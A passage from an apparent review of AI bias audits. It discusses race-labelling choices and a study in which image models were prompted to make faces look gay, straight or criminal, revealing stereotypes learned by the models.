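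Critics can answer that an audit with fixed labels relies on the assumptions it is supposed to test. Girrbach and colleagues used seven groups much like FairFace's. They found training pictures for their classifier by searching captions for countries and terms related to each group, so the labels partly built in the association between race and region. Anyone who then balanced a system's results across these seven groups would be treating them as the correct way to divide people.

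Both points can be right. Auditors can compare several sets of labels, report uncertain cases, and use self-reported race where people have agreed to give it. They can also keep the labels separate from the system they are testing, so the need for an audit doesn't by itself justify giving every deployed model a readable race category. Girrbach and colleagues share their race and gender labels and classifiers only on request, because tools that reveal bias could also help someone profile people.

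### Faces edited to look gay or straight

Most race labels record how someone perceived a face, but a picture offers no such basis for labeling sexual orientation. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, named after the discredited practice of judging character from facial appearance, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked two generative models, from Google and OpenAI, to make faces look gay or straight.

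The study started with 1,002 computer-generated faces and requested eight versions of each, one for each combination of four racial groups and the two orientations. The prompt told the models not to add other people, flags or symbols. Google's model refused almost none of the requests. OpenAI's model still refused 17% to 30% of them after five attempts, depending on the source of the faces.

The researchers then trained image classifiers to tell the "gay" versions from the "straight" ones. Accuracy was 83–84% for Google's model and 87–88% for OpenAI's. When they split pictures made with the same instruction into two groups, classifiers scored 50–53%, about chance. The two instructions therefore produced systematically different pictures.

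Selective refusals could explain some of the difference for OpenAI's model. It refused more requests for gay versions, and also more for Asian and Hispanic versions, so the "gay" and "straight" pictures it did produce may have had different racial mixes. Refusals can't explain the result for Google's model, which refused almost no requests.

Hair accounted for nearly half of what influenced another classifier when faces looked female, and about a quarter when they looked male. Datta and colleagues link this to stereotypes about lesbian women's haircuts, although the measure only shows where the useful cues were and doesn't identify the hairstyles the models drew. When the models wrote character sketches of the edited faces, they mentioned fashion and theatre more often for the "gay" versions, even though the prompt did not mention orientation.

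Both models consistently refused to answer when asked directly whether a person in a picture was gay or straight. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model has no such association. The researchers also requested versions with and without a criminal record, and the models complied more than 97% of the time. Classifiers distinguished the two with 71–87% accuracy, though scores varied considerably between runs.

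The original faces were computer-generated, so the people in them had no sexual orientation or criminal record for a feature to match. High accuracy here means only that the classifiers could identify which word was in the request. The requests did not specify hairstyle, clothes or expression, so the models had to supply the differences from what they had already learned. In this case, the use revealed a stereotype already in the models.
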